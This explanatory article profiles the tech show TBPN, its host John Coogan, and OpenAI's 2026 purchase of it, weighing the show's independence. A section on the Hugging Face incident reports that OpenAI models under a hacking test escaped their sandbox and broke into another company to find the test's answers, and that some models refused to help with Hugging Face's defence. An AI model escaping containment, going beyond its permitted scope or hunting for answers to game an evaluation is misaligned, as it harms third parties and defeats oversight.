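The hosts told Black that they had met with most of the big television networks but had no plans to sell. Hays said he could not imagine an acquisition "that doesn't make the content worse". Coogan expected the show to account for 90% of their income or net worth within a few years, and said he would be happy to be as big in 20 years as Andrew Ross Sorkin, the CNBC host and New York Times columnist.

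### AI researchers as star players

In the summer of 2025, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were competing for AI researchers with offers that Abruscato put at $100 million. TBPN covered the moves as a sports channel covers transfers, with breaking-news alerts and trading cards, and Abruscato considers this one of the main reasons people heard of the show. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its executives gave TBPN the sort of exclusive interviews that Black says technology journalists had spent years begging for. Coogan also treated AI forecasts as financial news. That summer, the commentator Dwarkesh Patel came on the show to discuss his revised estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most mental work, would arrive. Coogan told Black that Patel's essay "should have moved the markets" and ought to matter to any bank analyst covering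 the chip maker Nvidia.

The show's tone became more cautious in the autumn, as investors worried about an AI bubble and the hosts were told they seemed blindly in favour of technology. They talked more about workers losing jobs to AI and about chatbot-induced psychosis, in which talking to a chatbot appears to feed a person's delusions. They also criticised the industry's enthusiasm for adult content and gambling, though TBPN's published sponsor list includes Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Hays said they wanted to show that "technology is good, but we can still have real concerns around humanity".

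Coogan told Newcomer Pod that he and Hays had been "over the moon celebratory" about OpenAI's plans for advertisements in ChatGPT, which he thought nobody else supported. When people from OpenAI came on the show, the hosts asked whether the company could hit its targets and what the trade-offs were, but not whether the advertisements were a bad idea. Coogan believes this made for a better discussion, but it also let OpenAI's guests avoid the main objection to the plan.

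### Too friendly?

Even neutral descriptions of TBPN tend to mention how much its guests like it. The Journal wrote of its "perceived warmth" towards the industry, and The Information of a "warm embrace". Black is more critical, placing TBPN among outlets made by, for and about Silicon Valley, and funded by it. She argues that it can give friends caught up in a scandal a soft landing.

One of her examples is Augustus Doricko, a friend of the hosts who runs the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, people falsely blamed his company, and TBPN had him on the show. Inviting someone to answer a false accusation is reasonable, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. She also mentions several segments about Shaun Maguire, an investor who had posted an inflammatory attack on the politician Zohran Mamdani, but she doesn't report what the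 hosts said about Maguire.

Black discloses that the hosts once spent 40 minutes criticising her article about Christianity in the technology industry, which was somewhat critical of some of their friends. Hays said on air that she lacked "the literary chops and expertise" for truly groundbreaking work. He then called her to make peace and compared their new rivalry to professional wrestling. The attention made the article one of her most-read that year.

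Hays answers the general charge by calling TBPN the "Switzerland of technology". He argues that a venture firm with its own show will naturally promote the companies it has invested in, whereas TBPN often has competing companies and funds on the same episode. He also says the hosts feel responsible for calling out big companies, including those whose executives appear as guests. They told Black they were willing to question inflated valuations and unrealistic revenue projections, though her article gives no example.

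Coogan puts more weight on sympathy for founders. He told Newcomer Pod that he and Hays know how hard it is to start a company, so they respond to a poor pitch by joking about the jargon instead of telling the founder it is terrible. He calls this friendly approach "golden retriever mode". His harder questions are about whether a strategy or technical decision makes sense. He and Hays hosted the founder of Cluely, a start-up known for provocative marketing, three times, and came to think that a company might use outrage to introduce itself but could not build a business on it.

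Neither host claims to be a journalist. Abruscato says publicists offer the hosts exclusive news dozens of times a day, and that the hosts send it to newspapers such as the Journal, then invite the people involved to discuss it.

Having rivals on the same episode is good evidence that TBPN doesn't favour one company over another. But it does little to answer the complaint that the show favours the whole industry, because rival founders usually agree that technology companies deserve admiration and money. The show also depends on that industry for guests and income. Its sponsors have included the AI company Cognition, according to Moon FM's *TBPN Live*, and both hosts have made money by investing in start-ups.

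Coogan says complaints from investors and publicists rarely reach him, partly because a team now handles the booking. The month before, Abruscato had said both hosts still did "a ton" of that work themselves.

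## What did OpenAI's purchase of TBPN change, and what is his role now?

On 2 April 2026, Coogan opened TBPN by reading a blog post in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had bought the show. He told viewers it was not a late April Fools' joke. The Information reported that some OpenAI employees had suspected it was. Coogan later told Newcomer Pod that he had wanted to make the announcement on 1 April because he thought the confusion would be funny.

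### The price and the terms

Neither side disclosed the price. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, compared that figure with revenue of roughly $5 million in 2025 and a target of about $30 million for 2026. In July, when Newcomer Pod's interviewer suggested $200 million, Coogan replied, "We haven't commented. I don't think we ever will."

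If the price was $200 million, OpenAI would have paid 40 times TBPN's 2025 revenue, or about seven times what the show hoped to earn in 2026. OpenAI had announced a $122 billion funding round that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, so the purchase would have used less than 0.2% of the new money.

Coogan says he and Hays didn't invite rival bids. The show was profitable and they liked making it, so they told OpenAI it would have to offer a price that made sense. Hays gave a similar account on stage, according to The Publish Press' *TBPN’s 9 Lessons From Turning a Niche Livestream Into a 9-Figure Exit*. He said they had expected to do the show for 30 years and that not needing a buyer gave them leverage.

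TBPN became part of OpenAI's strategy organisation, reporting to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. The hosts were to keep making the show and help OpenAI with communications and marketing. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this independence. The wording of that clause does not appear to be public.

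The Wall Street Journal reported that TBPN's advertising business would wind down, and TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* described the closure as part of the deal. The advertisements disappeared at first, but by late July about ten sponsors had returned, including Ramp. Coogan called the break a reset. He said sponsors had signed up with an independent show and wanted to see whether it would stay independent before they came back. He didn't say whether OpenAI had originally wanted to end the advertisements permanently, so it's unclear whether the plan changed or the early reports mistook a pause for a closure.

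### What OpenAI wanted

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, championed the purchase. She told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" because OpenAI was driving such a large technological shift. She wrote that the company therefore had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI, centred on the people building and using it. TBPN already hosted such a conversation every day, and she thought supporting the show made more sense than recreating it. She also liked the hosts' marketing ideas and wanted to use them outside the show.

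Simo's message didn't mention OpenAI's troubles. The Information reported that the deal followed a series of public relations stumbles, and Shontell pointed out that OpenAI had been without a chief communications officer since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year. NPR's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), which Michigan Public republished, cited a March poll in which most American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

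The purchase also looked odd because Simo had recently told staff to stop chasing "side quests", and OpenAI had closed its video app Sora. TBPN had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) called TBPN "essentially just a few guys with a YouTube channel and an X account".

The size of the audience matters less if OpenAI mainly wants to reach the industry. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that the company was trying to control the conversation among tech insiders. Coogan's case for the deal also depends on insiders, but it is about sales. He told Newcomer Pod that he and Hays talk to the heads of large companies all day and, after the show ends at two o'clock, help OpenAI with its marketing, as they used to help their sponsors. Much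 of this work concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and other products for businesses, and he expects it to provide "complete justification for the deal".

Lehane had a broader aim, telling Semafor that OpenAI would give the hosts the resources to reach many more people. That aim fits less well with a show that avoids explaining its jargon and that its hosts designed for about 200,000 people in technology. In July, when Newcomer Pod's interviewer asked Coogan about his ambitions, he talked first about protecting the opening hour of conversation with Hays for the people who already enjoy it. The show may help OpenAI sell software to executives, but it seems unlikely to change the minds of voters who distrust AI.

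### Coogan and Sam Altman

Coogan explained the sale largely by pointing to his history with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a post on X quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI buys tech talk show TBPN in push to shape AI narrative*, he called the sale a "full circle moment" and wrote, "He funded my first company in 2013."

The 2013 news report *Soylent Closes $1.5M In Seed Funding From Lerer, Andreessen Horowitz* confirms the investment, listing Jack and Sam Altman among the investors through Hydrazine Capital. Fortune (2023) describes Hydrazine as Sam Altman's venture firm, which he started with money from the sale of his app and backing from Peter Thiel. But "funded" overstates his part, because the Altmans were only two of several investors in Soylent's $1.5 million seed round. Coogan had also already started Tryumph, so Soylent wasn't quite his first company.

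On the day of the sale, Coogan told TBPN's viewers about a later favour from Altman. A Soylent financing had badly stalled, and as a first-time founder, Coogan didn't know whether it would go through. He emailed Altman, who phoned him and sorted it out in about five minutes. Coogan said this helped him and not particularly Altman, and that it left him thinking of Altman as friendly to founders. He said he had told Bloomberg the story a couple of years earlier, but it still rests on his word.

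Coogan's career has crossed Altman's several times. Altman was running Y Combinator when Lucy went through it. The first deal Coogan saw in progress at Founders Fund was OpenAI's funding round after the release of ChatGPT. Altman was later the first head of a big AI laboratory to appear on TBPN.

All this helps explain why Coogan trusted the buyer. It also suggests that he would have been reluctant to criticize Altman even without the sale.

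It doesn't explain why the hosts changed their minds about selling. Months earlier, Hays had told Black that he couldn't imagine an acquisition that wouldn't make the content worse, and that they wanted to do the show indefinitely. They had watched other independent podcasters sell and lose what made their shows special. On 2 April he posted that "TBPN will stay the same", as TheWrap reported. But in his statement for OpenAI's announcement, he looked forward to "moving from commentary to real impact" in how people receive and understand AI. The hosts could take on this second job without changing the show, but it would give them a stake in the success of a company they discuss most days.

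### Who decides what the hosts say?

Critics doubted that the show could remain independent, whatever the agreement said. Semafor expected some guests and viewers to lose interest in what it called "the influence arm of one tech giant". Axios wondered whether OpenAI's competitors would still give interviews, and thought the show might eventually feature mostly OpenAI's current and potential partners and investors. O'Mara warned that an audience takes a programme less seriously once it looks like a company's publicity.

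Coogan answered on air that "we can say whatever we want because we're live". He said it would be very difficult to have somebody in the studio approving each sentence. Altman wrote on X that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and joked that he would help by making occasional stupid decisions.

Lehane gave a more persuasive answer, because it appealed to OpenAI's self-interest. He told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more independent it was and the more people recognised this. This turns O'Mara's warning into a reason for restraint, since OpenAI would waste its money if it made the hosts read out press releases.

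But these assurances mostly concern interference by managers. A host can go easy on an employer without being told to, and the live format doesn't prevent that. The editorial clause also doesn't cover the hosts' work after two o'clock. Coogan told Newcomer Pod that he wants to help OpenAI "win" with business customers, and the executives he interviews are the sort of people who decide whether to buy Codex. The show also runs ads for Codex.

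Newcomer Pod's interviewer also argued that if the hosts already liked OpenAI, their praise was worth more when OpenAI wasn't paying them. Coogan called this a good argument and agreed that people would always ask whether an opinion came from the relationship. But he replied that the value he and Hays add should outweigh the lost credibility. That is a reason for OpenAI to buy the show, but it gives viewers little reason to trust it.

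TheWrap thought the sale put less at risk than critics supposed, because TBPN had never done much reporting and was unlikely to uncover anything embarrassing about OpenAI under any owner. Coogan made a similar point on the day of the sale: "we were never in the scoop industry". But commentators also choose which questions to ask and which excuses to accept, and TBPN's choices faced a serious test in July.

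### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual restrictions switched off. The models found an unknown software flaw, escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

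TBPN led with the story on 22 July. In *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), a shortened version of that day's show, Coogan said plainly that an OpenAI test had escaped and hacked another company. He read out advice from Nikesh Arora, the head of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who thought OpenAI might have prevented the escape by first using its models to check its own systems for flaws. Coogan also dwelt on the awkward fact that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model because leading American models classified its defence as hacking and refused to help.

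He then argued with Tyler, a colleague who builds the show's software, about whether the models had misbehaved. Tyler thought the instructions mattered a lot, because OpenAI had told the models to find and use security flaws. Coogan compared the test to a maths exam that allows calculators but doesn't let students store the answers in them, and to a cage fight, where a fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee. He thought the models had violated the spirit of the test and that it was "reasonable to say it went too far". He also rejected a joke by the investor Bill Gurley implying that the computer had simply done what it was told.

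Coogan took a harder line than his colleague on a failure by his own employer, but he was fairly gentle with the company. The argument was mostly about what the models had done and what their instructions might have said, and much less about who at OpenAI had approved the test or what the company owed Hugging Face. He reassured viewers that finished products seemed very cautious, and said Codex had been slow and careful when he asked it to send him a text message. He didn't add at that point that he helps OpenAI market Codex. No one mentioned in the first fourteen minutes of the shortened show that OpenAI owns TBPN.

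Two days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that industry figures were pressing the company to explain how the hack had happened. On TBPN, by contrast, Tyler had said that full reports would probably come within a week or two, and Coogan seemed content to wait. The show later returned to the subject, and StationLM's *Hugging Face Security Breach by OpenAI Models* lists a 6 August episode that promised more details.

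### Other signs since April

When his independence on a story is in doubt, Coogan brings in an outside journalist. During a trial involving OpenAI soon after the purchase, TBPN invited Mike Isaac of the New York Times to describe what was happening, because viewers would know Isaac was independent. This is a sensible precaution, though the hosts still decide when a story needs it.

The hosts don't remind viewers that OpenAI owns TBPN every time OpenAI comes up. Coogan told Newcomer Pod that he has said it on air, that OpenAI appears on the show's on-screen ticker, and that the sale attracted so much attention that people already know. The interviewer agreed that constant disclosure can go too far. But people who listen to the audio version can't see the ticker, and someone who finds the show months later may well have missed the news in April. A short spoken reminder would take the hosts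 very little effort.

Not all of OpenAI's competitors have stayed away since the sale. In late July Coogan said he had just interviewed the head of Ideogram, an image-generation company that competes with one of OpenAI's products. He also said that when the hosts were discussing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, they had invited its makers on the show. Whether the leaders of OpenAI's biggest rivals appear would be a better test. On the day of the sale Coogan said he hoped to have other heads of AI laboratories on the show. Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, had not appeared by late July, but he hadn't come on before the sale either.

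The harshest recent assessment of TBPN is Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous Agents*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026. Paoletta writes that the hosts' analysis "hews close" to the wish of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders to shape regulation to suit themselves, which he finds unsurprising given that OpenAI owns the show. He also groups TBPN with podcasts that treated the Hugging Face attack as a technical curiosity or a business opportunity while lawmakers were calling for investigations. As an example, he cites Hays's remark that wherever there is fear, there is also an opportunity for commercial solutions.

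The remark supports the complaint that TBPN presents events from the industry's side. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed the show, because Black made much the same complaint before the sale and Paoletta says the hosts' views also suit Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Coogan's part in the July discussion was more critical than Hays's remark suggests. On the available evidence, the purchase has given a show that was already friendly to OpenAI a financial reason to stay that way, but hasn't turned it into a mouthpiece for the company.

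### Coogan's job in December 2026

Columbia Journalism Review still names Coogan as TBPN's co-host, alongside Hays. Coogan also works for OpenAI, which gave him no separate title in its announcement. There seem to be no reports of a change in TBPN's position under Lehane.

Coogan says his work for OpenAI doesn't include coaching Altman. When Newcomer Pod's interviewer asked about efforts to make Altman sound more human, Coogan said this wasn't a priority and that his thoughts on the subject probably reach the company through the show. As an example, he cited a post about Steve Jobs that people inside OpenAI had read.

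Coogan left his post at Founders Fund about a year before the sale, and has said that he wasn't investing for the firm while he was there. His connection with Lucy is less clear. In a profile published early in 2026, Black described Lucy as Coogan's company and said that one of the hosts "runs" it. But Renteln has been Lucy's chief executive, and Coogan has said that he and Hays "burned all the other ships" to work on TBPN full time. He is probably still a shareholder, since there is no sign that he has sold his stake, but he is unlikely to manage the company day to day.
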